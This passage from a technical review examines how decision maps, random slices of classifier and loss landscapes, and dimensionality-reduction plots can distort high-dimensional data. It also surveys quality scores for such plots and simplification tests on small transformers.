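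For DBM and SDBM, the measured dimension was exactly two almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.2, with values of up to 9 near the data points. When Wang and Telea sampled the regions with high values more finely, those values also came out very close to two, so DeepView still produces a surface, though a tightly crumpled one.

An inverse projection made of ordinary neural network layers can cover no more than a surface when it starts from a flat image, because such layers can't increase intrinsic dimension. The two-dimensional result for DBM and SDBM was therefore predictable. Wang and Telea point out that continuous maps in general don't have this limit, since a space-filling curve is a continuous line that passes through every point of a square. The measurements are more useful for showing how bent the surfaces are and how little of the data's variety they retain. By the same estimate,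 the MNIST digits had about 53 dimensions originally, but after a trip through the projection and back they had about 4 with DBM, 2 with SDBM and 6 with DeepView.

### Smooth surfaces and crumpled ones

A year later, Wang and Telea's *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2025) extended the comparison to all six inverse projections they knew of. The three new ones were RBF, which fits a smooth surface exactly through every data point; iLAMP, which pieces together small flat patches; and iMDS, which computes each input from its distances to randomly chosen data points.

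All six essentially covered a two-dimensional surface. The output of iMDS was a plane with a lot of random noise added, which made it seem at first to cover more. On MNIST it turned digits into static, with a mean squared error of about 619,000, compared with 0.04 for DBM.

The other methods trade smoothness against closeness to the data. iLAMP's surface passes exactly through every data point, but on the Iris data it broke up into what Wang and Telea call a "triangle soup". A crumpled surface can cross a simple boundary many times. The real boundary of logistic regression is a plane, but the DeepView and iLAMP maps showed jagged lines and disconnected islands. A reader who saw only those maps might think the classifier was erratic.

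Wang and Telea therefore recommend the smoother methods: DBM, SDBM and RBF combined with UMAP. These methods produce maps that are easier to read, but a smooth map can still omit important features. In the new tests, none of the six methods showed the decision tree's two separate regions. DBM had shown them in 2024 with UMAP as its projection, but missed them in 2025 with multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to preserve distances. The earlier success therefore depended on where the surface happened to run, not on a general strength of DBM.

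The smooth methods can also lose detail near the drawn boundaries, where viewers look most closely. Wang and Telea measured how far the artificial input moves in the original space from one pixel to the next. For DBM and SDBM on the higher-dimensional data, the biggest jumps lined up well with the drawn boundaries. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a boundary may therefore be much farther apart in the original space than neighbouring pixels elsewhere, and the map shows little of what happens between them. None of the six methods tries to place its surface near the real decision boundary.

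Drawing the map in three dimensions wouldn't solve this. When Wang and Telea gave the inverse projection up to 25 input dimensions instead of two, the error fell, but the intrinsic dimension of the output levelled off, often well below that of the data.

### LCIP: a surface that the user can move

If one surface isn't enough, a user might look at many. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) introduces an inverse projection whose surface the user can move through the original space. LCIP stands for loss-controlled inverse projection, where "loss" means the information that the projection discards.

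LCIP trains a network to produce 16 numbers, z, that summarise what the projection lost about each data point. A second network rebuilds the data point from z and its position on the plot. LCIP also trains a third network to predict the position from z alone, and trains the first to make those predictions fail, so that z holds only what the position doesn't. With MNIST digits and t-SNE, the position mostly determined which digit appeared, and z determined the handwriting style.

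An empty pixel has no z of its own, so LCIP estimates one from the data points. The user then chooses a source position s on the plot and a target data point t. A slider sets a strength α, and the z at each pixel p changes to

z(p) + α · K(p, s) · (z(t) − z(s))

The factor K is 1 at the source and falls towards zero with distance from it. When α is 0, the map is an ordinary decision map. As α rises, the surface near the source bulges towards the target, and the colours change to show what the classifier predicts there. A negative α pushes the surface away from the target.

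Each position of the slider still gives a single surface with an intrinsic dimension of about two. When Wang and colleagues combined the artificial inputs from 50 slider positions with one target, the estimate rose to about three, as expected for a surface moving in one direction. The second network takes two coordinates and 16 other numbers as input, so all the surfaces LCIP can produce lie within a set of at most 18 dimensions, while the input space for MNIST has 784.

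Within that set, LCIP depends on the user to know where to look. Wang and colleagues used it to make decision maps only for artificial data with three dimensions and six classes, where they could see the whole space anyway. They tested it more thoroughly for editing pictures of animals. Fifteen participants tried to tell its pictures from real photographs and were right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Realistic pictures matter for decision maps because the older methods often produce implausible inputs in the empty parts of a plot, such as a blend of a high-heeled shoe and a boot, and how a classifier labels such a blend has little bearing on how it labels real shoes. But users steer LCIP by looking at the pictures it produces. They can't look at activation vectors in the same way, and Wang and colleagues accept that control is less intuitive for such data.

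### ShapDBM: projecting what the classifier responds to

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) changes the first step in making a decision map. The paper's classifier for SVHN, a collection of almost 100,000 photographs of house numbers, was 95.3% accurate. But on an ordinary decision map made with t-SNE, only 25.3% of the photographs landed on a pixel of the class that the classifier had given them. The map was broken into many tiny islands, which wrongly suggested that the classifier performed badly.

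ShapDBM projects Shapley values instead of the photographs. A pixel's Shapley value measures how much that pixel contributes to the classifier's output, averaged over many combinations of the other pixels being present or absent. Two photographs of the digit 2 in different colours may be far apart as lists of brightness values, but if the classifier relies on the same strokes in both, their Shapley values are similar. The inverse projection still produces photographs, so that the classifier can process them.

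On the house numbers, the share of photographs on a pixel of the right colour rose from 25.3% to 85.4%. But it fell from about 96% to 91.8% on MNIST, and from 49.4% to 44.4% on four classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs, for a classifier that was right 89.9% of the time. This score also ignores every pixel without a photograph on it, although the purpose of a decision map is to show those pixels.

Watkin and colleagues found on the new map that the digits 3 and 7 each occupied several separate regions. The photographs in some regions showed bright digits on dark backgrounds, and those in others showed dark digits on bright backgrounds. They then trained a network with a filter that reduced the 3s and 7s to their edges, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. This gain counts only if they didn't also filter the test photographs by class, because a filter applied only to 3s and 7s would reveal which photographs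 showed those digits. But the discovery of the bright and dark groups doesn't depend on the gain. It is a good example of exploration because they used the map to decide which photographs to examine, then confirmed the pattern in the photographs themselves.

ShapDBM still shows one fixed surface. Its artificial photographs are poor copies of the originals. Their colours are muted on SVHN, and on CIFAR they do not resemble the originals at all. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable, even useful, because it shows how the classifier behaves farther from the data. That is a weak defence if the aim is to learn how the classifier treats realistic photographs. The Shapley values are also slow to compute. The full SVHN map took about 21 hours, although a sample of 10,000 photographs gave a similar score in about three.

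### How far away a boundary looks in a random slice

A simpler way to picture a classifier is to skip the inverse projection and cut a flat slice through the original space. The slice usually passes through one input of interest, in two directions chosen at random. Distances on the slice are real distances in the original space, unlike those on a decision map, but the slice can still make the boundary seem much farther from the input than it is.

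Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat and lies at a distance m. Let w be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. A change to the photograph crosses the boundary once it has moved a distance m along w, whatever it does in other directions. Now take a plane through the photograph, spanned by two random directions u and v of length 1 at right angles to each other. The direction w generally doesn't lie in this plane. Its shadow on the plane has length

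s = √((w · u)² + (w · v)²)

The shortest path to the boundary within the plane follows the projection of w onto the plane. Moving one unit along this projection moves only s units along w, so the boundary appears at a distance of m/s.

To find the typical size of s, imagine d random axes at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of w's components along all d axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The plane contains two of the axes, so s² is 2/d on average, and

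apparent distance ≈ m · √(d/2)

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and √(3,072/2) is about 39. If a change of size 0.5 in the right direction flips the label, in a random slice the required change will appear to be about 39 times as large, or about 20. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 alters each by about 0.009, or roughly 2 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which would be very hard to see. A change of size 20 alters each by about 92 levels, which would nearly obliterate the picture.

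The slice might happen to run in a lucky direction, but this is extremely unlikely. The chance that the boundary appears closer than a distance D is

(1 − m²/D²)^((d − 2)/2)

In the example, half of all random slices show the boundary more than 23.5 away. About 2% show it within 10, and about two in ten million show it within 5. The chance that a slice shows it within 1, which is still twice the true distance, is about 1 in 10¹⁹², so looking at a hundred slices instead of one hardly helps.

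These figures assume that the boundary is a single flat sheet, and that it stays flat out to the place where the slice meets it, about 20 away. Real boundaries may be different in several ways:

- **The boundary may wrap around the photograph.** If it is a sphere of radius 0.5 with the photograph at its centre, every slice shows the correct distance.
- **There may be many boundaries nearby.** If the photograph sits in the middle of a box with a pair of flat walls for each of the 3,072 numbers, all at a distance of 0.5, the nearest wall in a random slice appears about 7 away. That is still 13 times too far, but better than 39.
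- **The boundary may curve away from the photograph.** Suppose the other class occupies a ball of radius 100 whose surface comes within 0.5 of the photograph. Only about two random slices in ten million meet the ball at all. Yet the ball is enormous in this space, where no two valid photographs are more than about 55 apart.

The flat-boundary formula does not give a worst case, because nearly every random slice can miss a pocket of another class. The formula also leaves out the limits on brightness. If every number in the photograph starts at 0.5, a random change of size 20 pushes about a sixth of them below 0 or above 1, so the slice no longer shows valid photographs at that distance.

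A slice that contains w shows the true distance to the boundary. Someone can look for w by searching for the smallest change that flips the label, then draw a slice through it, but the search has already found the flip and the picture only illustrates it. Decision maps aren't random slices either. In Wang and Telea's Iris experiments, the map's surface crossed the real boundary roughly at right angles, which is the best angle for showing how close a boundary is. It is unknown whether this also happens with thousands of dimensions.

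A change of colour within a slice is a real change in the classifier's prediction, and anyone can check it at the inputs shown. Showing that no change exists anywhere in a region takes a formal proof.

### What a random plane shows of the loss

Plots of the loss usually work in the same way. Let θ* be the parameters of a trained network, written as one long list of N numbers. The plotter draws two random directions η and δ and shows the loss at

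θ* + αη + βδ

for a range of values of α and β. The literature often calls this a random projection, but it is a slice.

People use such plots to judge whether training has ended at a minimum, where every small change to the parameters increases the loss. The alternative is often a saddle, where some changes increase the loss and others decrease it, as at a mountain pass. The slope is zero at both, but the curvature differs. The Hessian, the matrix of all the second derivatives of the loss, has N perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and the loss has curvature κᵢ along the i-th. The point is a minimum if all the curvatures are positive and a saddle if some are positive and others negative.

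Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked out which of these curvatures a random plane shows. Take the Hessian's special directions as axes, and let ηᵢ and δᵢ be the components of the two random directions along them. Each component is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Close to θ*, the loss on the plane is

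L(θ*) + ½ (Aα² + 2Bαβ + Cβ²)

where

A = Σᵢ κᵢηᵢ²,  B = Σᵢ κᵢηᵢδᵢ,  C = Σᵢ κᵢδᵢ²

The average of ηᵢ² is 1, so the average of A is the sum of all the curvatures, κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_N, which is the trace of the Hessian. C has the same average. The average of ηᵢδᵢ is zero, so B is zero on average. The average plot therefore has the same curvature in every direction. Even if the original point is a saddle, the average plot is a round bowl when the trace is positive, a dome when it is negative and flat when it is zero.

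One good use of random slices is estimating the trace of the Hessian. Böttcher and Wheeler measured the curvature of the loss along many random lines and averaged the results, which gave a correct estimate without computing the Hessian itself. But in one of their later tests, reported in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the average took between 1,000 and 10,000 slices to stabilize, while a published figure usually shows only one.

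### A saddle that looks like a minimum

Suppose the loss curves upwards with curvature 1 along 1,000 directions and downwards with curvature −1 along 900. Almost half of these directions lead to a lower loss, but the trace of the Hessian is 1,000 − 900 = 100, so the average curvature over random directions is positive. A single plot can differ from this average, so it may still show the saddle.

The curvature A along one random direction averages 100. Each ηᵢ² has a variance of 2, so A has a variance of 2 × 1,900 = 3,800 and a standard deviation of about 62. A is negative only if it falls more than 1.6 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 5% of the time. So about 95% of random lines through this saddle curve upwards.

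A plane has a better chance of revealing the saddle because it contains many lines. When many directions contribute, the numbers A, B and C are close to normally distributed, and the chance that a random plane shows a saddle comes out as

(1/√2) · exp(−t² / 4q)

where t is the trace and q is the sum of the squared curvatures. Here t is 100 and q is 1,900, so the chance is 0.71 × 0.27, or about 19%. The other 81% of random planes show what looks like a minimum. The table gives the same calculation for other saddles.

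| Upward directions | Downward directions | Trace | Random planes that show a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | practically none |

Böttcher and Wheeler's simulations mostly agree with the formula. With equal numbers of upward and downward directions, they later found that the saddle was invisible in about 30% of random planes, close to the formula's 29%. Their earlier figure of 25% came from treating the two curvatures of each plot as independent, which they aren't. With 800 upward and 200 downward directions, the saddle was invisible in all 10,000 of their random planes.

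They report that only about 0.5% of random planes showed the saddle with 1,000 upward directions. They say this saddle has 900 downward directions, but their formula for the loss gives it 800. The reported 0.5% is much closer to the table's 0.3% for 800 downward directions than to its 19% for 900.

Random planes also make a loss surface look flatter than it is. If a surface has a curvature of 1 in 1,000 perpendicular directions and −1 in another 1,000, its curvature along a random direction of length 1 is typically only about 0.03 in size, because the upward and downward contributions nearly cancel. Some researchers have treated a flat loss surface around a trained network as a sign that the network will do well on new data. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against judging flatness from random slices, because the apparent flatness may come only from this cancellation.

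They also dispute a statement in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, an influential 2018 paper by Hao Li and colleagues, that the curvatures in a random plot are weighted averages of the curvatures in the full space. They say that the plot averages the entries of the Hessian instead. But the two descriptions are compatible. A is a sum of the κᵢ with weights ηᵢ², which are never negative, and the curvature in any other direction within the plane is also a sum of the κᵢ with nonnegative weights. If such a sum is negative, at least one κᵢ must be negative. So a point where the slope is zero can't be a minimum if the plot curves downward there, but an upward curve in every plotted direction isn't enough to show that the point is a minimum.

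### Slices along Hessian directions

Böttcher and Wheeler address this by plotting the loss along the Hessian directions with the largest positive and largest negative curvature instead of random directions, so that a saddle point looks like a saddle in the plot.

The Hessian itself is too large to write down. The smaller network in their experiments, ResNet-56, has 855,770 parameters, so its Hessian has more than 700 billion entries. But the special directions can be found from products of the Hessian with a vector v, and these need only two rounds of ordinary differentiation. The program computes the slope of the loss, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result:

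Hv = ∇(∇L · v)

A standard algorithm uses repeated multiplication to find the curvature with the largest absolute value, which was 5,007.9 for ResNet-56. The program then subtracts this number from every curvature and runs the algorithm again. The subtraction changes the curvature at the opposite end of the range from −16.4 to −5,024.3, which now has the largest absolute value, so the algorithm finds it.

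The negative curvature means that training had stopped at a saddle, but the same point looked like a minimum in random slices. A random direction of length 1 has, on average, only 1/855,770 of its squared length along any given direction, so the steepest downward curvature adds only about −0.00002 to the curvature in a random slice. The second network, DenseNet-121, has almost 7 million parameters, and its extreme curvatures were 1,937.5 and −109.1. It also looked like a minimum in random slices and a saddle in the chosen slice.

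The chosen slice of DenseNet-121 also led to a better fit to the training images, since a short way along the downward direction the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the end of training. But the loss on test images was large there, so moving downward on such a plot can make a network worse at classifying new images.

The chosen slice exaggerates in the opposite direction from a random one. Because it shows only the two extremes of curvature, it looks much the same whether one direction in 855,770 curves downwards or half of them do. A viewer can't tell from it how hard the saddle would be to escape by chance, or what the loss does in the other 855,768 directions. The two curvatures also describe the loss only close to θ*, and farther out the plot has the same limits as any other slice.

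The picture adds little to the numbers used to make it when the question is whether the point is a minimum. The point isn't a minimum if the smallest curvature is clearly negative, and it is a local minimum if the smallest curvature is clearly positive and the slope is zero. Calculating the smallest curvature takes every direction into account, which no two-dimensional slice can do.

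## Measuring how much a given plot distorts

The theorems about projections limit how accurate whole families of plots can be, but a particular plot may come close to its limit or fall far short of it. Anyone who has the original data can measure this by comparing the plot's distances, or its lists of neighbours, with the original ones. Another kind of test checks whether the model still works when it receives only the information in the plot.

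### Trustworthiness and continuity

Precision and recall count a plot's false neighbours and missed neighbours. Trustworthiness and continuity also take into account how badly wrong each one is. To calculate them for a plot of n points, choose a neighbourhood size k, such as 10. For each point i, list its k nearest points in the original space and its k nearest dots on the page. Let U(i) be the false neighbours, which are on the second list only, and let r(i, j) be the rank of point j when all the other points are sorted by their original distance from i. Trustworthiness, as *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formula, is

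T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ (r(i, j) − k)

where the inner sum runs over the false neighbours j in U(i). Continuity has the same form but penalises missed neighbours. Let V(i) be the points on the first list only, and let r̂(i, j) be the rank of j by distance from i on the page:

C = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ (r̂(i, j) − k)

Here the inner sum runs over the missed neighbours j in V(i). A false neighbour just outside the original list has rank k + 1 and adds a penalty of 1. The farthest point in the dataset has rank n − 1 and adds a penalty of n − 1 − k. As long as k is less than n/2, the fraction in front scales the largest possible total to 1, so both scores run from 0 to 1.

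Suppose six activation vectors, A to F, lie in that order around a ring, with a slightly wider gap between F and A than between the other adjacent pairs. A plot cuts the ring at this gap and lays the points out in an evenly spaced line, much as t-SNE did with Li and Mossel's circle. With k = 2, the fraction is 2/(6 × 2 × 5) = 1/30.

On the ring, A's two nearest neighbours are B and F. On the page they are B and C. C is a false neighbour, but only a mild one, since its original rank is 3, so it costs 1 point. F is a missed neighbour at the far end of the line, with a rank of 5 on the page, so it costs 3 points. The same thing happens to F, which gains D and loses A. The other four points keep both their neighbours. Therefore

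T = 1 − (1 + 1)/30 = 0.93

C = 1 − (3 + 3)/30 = 0.80

Continuity is lower because the plot has torn the data. If the data had formed the line and the plot had bent it into the ring, the two scores would be swapped. Both lists always have k members, so each false neighbour takes the place of one missed neighbour, and the scores differ only in how far out of place each kind is. According to Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă's *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026), Venna and Kaski found a basic trade-off between the two scores.

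In large datasets, high values of these scores are weak evidence that a plot preserves neighbours. A random scatter of 10,000 dots has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, because a random neighbour is on average halfway down the ranking. Suppose k is 10 and all ten of every point's plotted neighbours are false, with original ranks that average 110. The average penalty is then 110 − 10 = 100, so trustworthiness is 1 − 200/19,969, or 0.99, even though the plot's precision is zero.

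A trustworthiness of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that dots plotted side by side usually come from the same broad part of the data. It doesn't show that the ten dots nearest a prompt are the ten prompts that the model represents most similarly to it. High continuity is evidence that the plot hasn't scattered similar points widely, which makes it less likely that a gap between two large groups is a tear.

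### Stress and the Shepard diagram

Other scores compare distances. A Shepard diagram has one dot for every pair of points, with the pair's original distance on the horizontal axis and its distance on the page on the vertical axis. In a perfect plot, all the dots lie on a straight line rising from the origin. False neighbours, which are far apart in the data but close on the page, appear at the bottom right, and missed neighbours appear at the top left. A PCA plot never lengthens a distance, so its Shepard diagram has no dots above the diagonal. If all the points are equidistant in the data, the dots lie on a vertical line under any projection.

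Stress condenses the diagram into one number. If dᵢⱼ is the original distance between two points and δᵢⱼ is their distance on the page, the version that researchers call normalised stress is

√( Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

where both sums run over all pairs. Lower is better, and a plot with all its dots in one place scores exactly 1.

A serious flaw of normalised stress is that it changes when someone enlarges the plot. For example, four points that are all 1 unit apart in three dimensions can be drawn at the corners of a square. If the sides are 1 unit long, the diagonals are 1.41 and the stress is 0.24. If the sides are 2 units long, the stress is 1.33. The larger square contains the same information, but it scores worse than a plot that draws all four points in the same place, which has a stress of 1.

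To see why, multiply all the distances on the page by α:

Σ (dᵢⱼ − αδᵢⱼ)² = Σ dᵢⱼ² − 2α Σ dᵢⱼδᵢⱼ + α² Σ δᵢⱼ²

This is a parabola in α, with its lowest point at α = Σ dᵢⱼδᵢⱼ / Σ δᵢⱼ². For the square with sides of 1 unit, the best α is 0.85, which reduces the stress to 0.17. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) proposes always using the best α and calls the result scale-normalised stress.

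The flaw matters because different programs produce plots of very different sizes. Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, plotted the Iris flower data with t-SNE, with multidimensional scaling (MDS) and as a random scatter. By changing only the size of the plots, they could produce all six possible rankings of their quality. When the plots were more than nine times their default size, the random scatter had the lowest stress.

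The later paper repeated the comparison on 24 datasets, with MDS as the baseline because it is designed to minimise stress. At the default sizes, the random scatter never had lower stress than MDS. When Smelser and colleagues made every plot ten times larger, the random scatter had lower stress in 79.6% of trials. MDS had already matched the original distances, so enlarging its plots made the plotted distances ten times too long, whereas the random dots started in a square only 1 unit wide. With scale-normalised stress, the random scatter never scored better than MDS at either size.

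Smelser and colleagues also recalculated the stress of plots from a large published survey of projection methods. MDS came first under both measures, but t-SNE came last on about 80% of the datasets under normalised stress and second on about 80% under scale-normalised stress. The divergence that t-SNE minimises has a similar problem as a quality score. It ranked t-SNE ahead of MDS, and MDS ahead of the random scatter, in 92% of runs at the default size and in 68% at ten times that size. So comparing two methods by stress or divergence means little unless the researchers state how they fixed the scale.

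Even at the best scale, stress supports only claims about the overall layout. Stress squares each error, so a 10% error in a distance of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a 10% error in a distance of 10. A plot can therefore get every point's close neighbours wrong and still have low stress.

Another common score is the rank correlation of the Shepard diagram, which measures whether longer original distances are also longer on the page. Resizing the plot doesn't affect it. For a dataset of wine measurements, the correlation was 0.36 for MDS and 0.001 for a random scatter.

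Scores based on ranks can't distinguish Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets from the original data. The impostors have far weaker clusters, but their distances keep the same order, so the same plot gets exactly the same trustworthiness, continuity and rank correlation for both. Stress generally differs between them because it depends on the sizes of the distances. Someone who claims that two groups are far apart needs a measure that depends on those sizes, or better still the distances themselves.

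### When a good average hides a misplaced minority

All these scores are averages over points or pairs, so they can stay high when a small part of the plot is badly wrong. Suppose a plot of 10,000 points is perfect except that it takes 100 points from random places in the data and draws them together as a small island. Each island point's plotted neighbours have random ranks in the data, so it receives about half of the maximum penalty. But island points make up only 1% of the total, so trustworthiness is still about 0.995, and continuity is at least 0.98. A viewer would probably take the island for the most interesting thing in the plot, although the data contain no such cluster.

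A simple remedy is to colour each dot by its own share of the penalty instead of adding up the shares. In the ring example, A and F would stand out at the two ends of the line, and the other four dots would have no colour. Separate colours for missed and false neighbours would also show whether the plot had torn or folded the data at each dot.

Sankaran and colleagues replace each dot with an ellipse, as map-makers do to show how a flat map stretches the globe. A large ellipse means that the plot has inflated distances around that point, and a long, thin one means that it has stretched one direction more than the other. They tested this on two clusters of 500 points each, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP drew the clusters at about the same size, but the ellipses were visibly larger in the narrower one. On 2,683 blood cells, the direction of stretching differed between cell types,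 so a centimetre on the page represented different original distances in different places. Because the method estimates each ellipse from the point's original neighbours, unrelated points drawn on top of them don't change it. Detecting these false neighbours requires a separate check.

### Comparison with shuffled data

Colours and ellipses show where the error is largest, but not how large an error has to be before the reader should distrust a dot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* sets a threshold by comparing the plot with a plot of shuffled data. Its procedure for each cell is as follows:

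1. Take the half of the dataset nearest to the cell on the page, from nearest to farthest, and list the distances on the page.
2. Take the half nearest to it in the original space, again from nearest to farthest, and list their distances on the page too.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists. If the plot has kept the cell's neighbours in the right order, the lists are identical and the correlation is 1.
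4. Shuffle each gene's values among the cells, which destroys any real similarity between them. Project the shuffled data and calculate the same correlations.
5. Label a dot "dubious" if its correlation is no higher than the 5th percentile of the shuffled ones, and "trustworthy" if it is at least as high as the 95th.

The researchers applied scDEED to a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. It labelled 92.84% of the dots trustworthy and 4.77%, about 1,190 dots, dubious. Most of the dubious dots formed small clusters. One type of nerve cell appeared as two clusters, one of them dubious, although the gene activity of the two was almost indistinguishable. A biologist might well have reported the second cluster as a new cell type. When the researchers raised the perplexity from 40 to 230, the two clusters merged and the dubious share fell to 0.51%.

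The label "trustworthy" means only that a dot did better than most dots in a plot of noise. The absence of the label "dubious" is even weaker evidence, because a dot placed no better than chance would be labeled dubious only about 5% of the time. In a UMAP plot of 29,297 mouse lung cells, 3.14% of the dots were dubious and 50.71% were trustworthy, which leaves about 46% with no clear evidence either way.

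The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. When the researchers compared only the nearest 5% of cells instead of the default nearest half, almost all the Hydra dots counted as trustworthy, and several of the dubious clusters passed. Those clusters were internally sound but misplaced relative to other clusters. So the default setting mainly tests where the plot puts a group, rather than whether a cell's ten nearest dots are right.

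A researcher could apply the same method to activation vectors by shuffling each coordinate's values across inputs instead of each gene's values across cells.

### Small changes to one point

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, instead test whether a dot would stay in the same part of the plot if its original point moved a little. t-SNE has no formula for placing a new or altered point, so they hold all the other dots fixed and move this one to wherever t-SNE's loss is lowest.

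They first tried this with two overlapping clusters, adding a point and moving it steadily in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way across, its dot in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. A point that lies between two clusters can therefore look in the plot as if it clearly belongs to one of them.

The perturbation score measures such jumps. If f(x) is the position that the dot would take for an original point x, the score of a point xᵢ drawn at yᵢ is

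max ‖f(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖

where λ is the length of the shift, which the user chooses, and e ranges over the first three principal components of the data and their opposites.

A second measure, the singularity score, covers extremely small changes in the data. It is the inverse of the smallest curvature of the loss around the dot. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the score is high and a tiny change in the data can move the dot far. When the perplexity was too low, t-SNE broke the data into spurious fragments and high scores appeared all over the plot. At better settings, they appeared mostly at the edges of clusters. Liu and colleagues recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly.

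They tested the perturbation score on a ResNet-18 neural network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They collected its activation vectors for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for pictures of textures, which belong to none of its classes. The t-SNE plot put some of the textures inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars, where a viewer without labels would have mistaken them for members. In three such clusters, the perturbation score separated the textures from the real members with an average AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen texture has a higher score than a randomly chosen member, and guessing would give 0.5. Kernel PCA, a standard method for detecting unusual data, reached 0.698. The perturbation score is therefore useful for choosing which dots to investigate, but about a quarter of the time it ranks a real member above a texture.

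It is also slow. The exact score took 35.2 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points. Approximations and a rule that skips dots in the middle of clusters reduced this to an average of 0.47 seconds per point. The singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

Both scores assume that changing one point hardly moves the other dots. Liu and colleagues checked this by adding a point and running t-SNE again. The layout changed by about 4% to 7% overall with 1,000 points and 3% to 4% with 5,000. But they started each rerun from the original layout, which makes a large change less likely. The assumption can fail badly. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the average of the data, two clear clusters disappeared. A low perturbation score doesn't rule out that kind of instability.

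### Disagreement between the tests

These tests can produce opposite results on the same plot. Liu and colleagues ran several of them on a t-SNE plot of a rolled-up sheet, which t-SNE had torn in two. The perturbation score was high only along the tear. scDEED flagged most of the dots as dubious, and so did EMBEDR, which compares each point's share of t-SNE's loss with the share expected by chance. On the Hydra plot, EMBEDR again flagged most of the dots, but scDEED flagged fewer than 5%.

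The scDEED paper argues that EMBEDR must be wrong about Hydra, because otherwise the published plot would be meaningless. This assumes that the plot is meaningful, which is what the tests are meant to check. The paper's evidence from gene activity is better. EMBEDR flagged cells in both nerve-cell clusters, but their gene activity looked no different from that of the unflagged cells.

The tests also lead to different settings. For a dataset of mouse brain cells, the singularity score led to a perplexity of 95. scDEED gave 10 or 145, depending on which of its two selection rules was used. EMBEDR gave 145, and DynamicViz, which measures how much a plot changes when the data are resampled, gave 10. Each paper's comparison favours the method it introduces, and there is no agreed standard for a correct plot.

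The tests disagree mostly because they measure different things. On the rolled-up sheet, most dots may really have had badly ordered neighbours across half of the dataset, even though only those near the tear would have moved far after a small change. The right test therefore depends on the claim. The perturbation score is relevant to a claim that a particular prompt belongs to one cluster and not another, while scDEED is more relevant to a claim about which clusters are close to each other.

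### Running the model on the reduced activations

All the measures so far treat every distance in the original space as equally important, but the model's output may depend on some tiny distances and not on some large ones. A more direct test is to replace the activation vectors with their reduced versions, run the rest of the model and measure how much its output changes. This is easy with PCA, because every dot corresponds to a point on a known plane in the original space. With t-SNE or UMAP, the test requires an inverse projection, which adds its own errors.

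*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to small transformers. It concentrated on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and each token takes in the most information from the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. The researchers collected these vectors for 1,000 training sequences and used a method closely related to PCA to find the directions that account for most of their size. They then projected all queries and keys onto the top few directions before the model compared them.

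The first task was to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model had two layers and vectors of 32 numbers. It matched brackets perfectly in new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, almost perfectly in sequences with new patterns, and with about 75% accuracy in sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

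Plots of the queries and keys seemed to explain how it did this. Brackets at different depths appeared in different places, and one plotted direction separated odd depths from even ones. The reduced vectors also seemed sufficient on familiar patterns. The simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time with only four dimensions left in the second layer.

But on new patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. At depths of 11 and 12, even eight dimensions were too few to reproduce some of the original's correct answers. A researcher who tested only familiar sequences would have concluded that the model didn't need the extra dimensions, because they made little difference there.

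Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another version of the experiment, Friedman and colleagues left the vectors unchanged but forced each token to attend only to its best match. The simplified model reproduced the original's behaviour well on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. The models had four layers with four attention heads each and learned from Java functions. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and tested the models on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. Agreement did not show a similar drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

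The effect was small when the model predicted spaces and common keywords. It was much larger for names that had appeared earlier in the function, which the model has to find and copy. With 16 dimensions left in one head, agreement on these names fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. An average over all characters would have largely hidden this drop, because most characters don't depend on that head.

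Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, the reduced directions come from training data, so they may omit directions that matter only for other inputs. Adding more varied data to the calculation could fix that. Second, a feature may have little variance even when the data include it, as Lampinen and colleagues found for features that are hard to compute. More data wouldn't fix this, because the method would still rank the feature too low.

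The researchers tested only small models and changed one component at a time, leaving large language models and larger circuits to future work. The percentages of agreement therefore can't be applied to a model such as Llama 3.3 70B. But the reasons for the gap don't depend on model size, and Delisle and Tan's results from Qwen-2.5-7B show that explained variance is a poor substitute for the test in large models.

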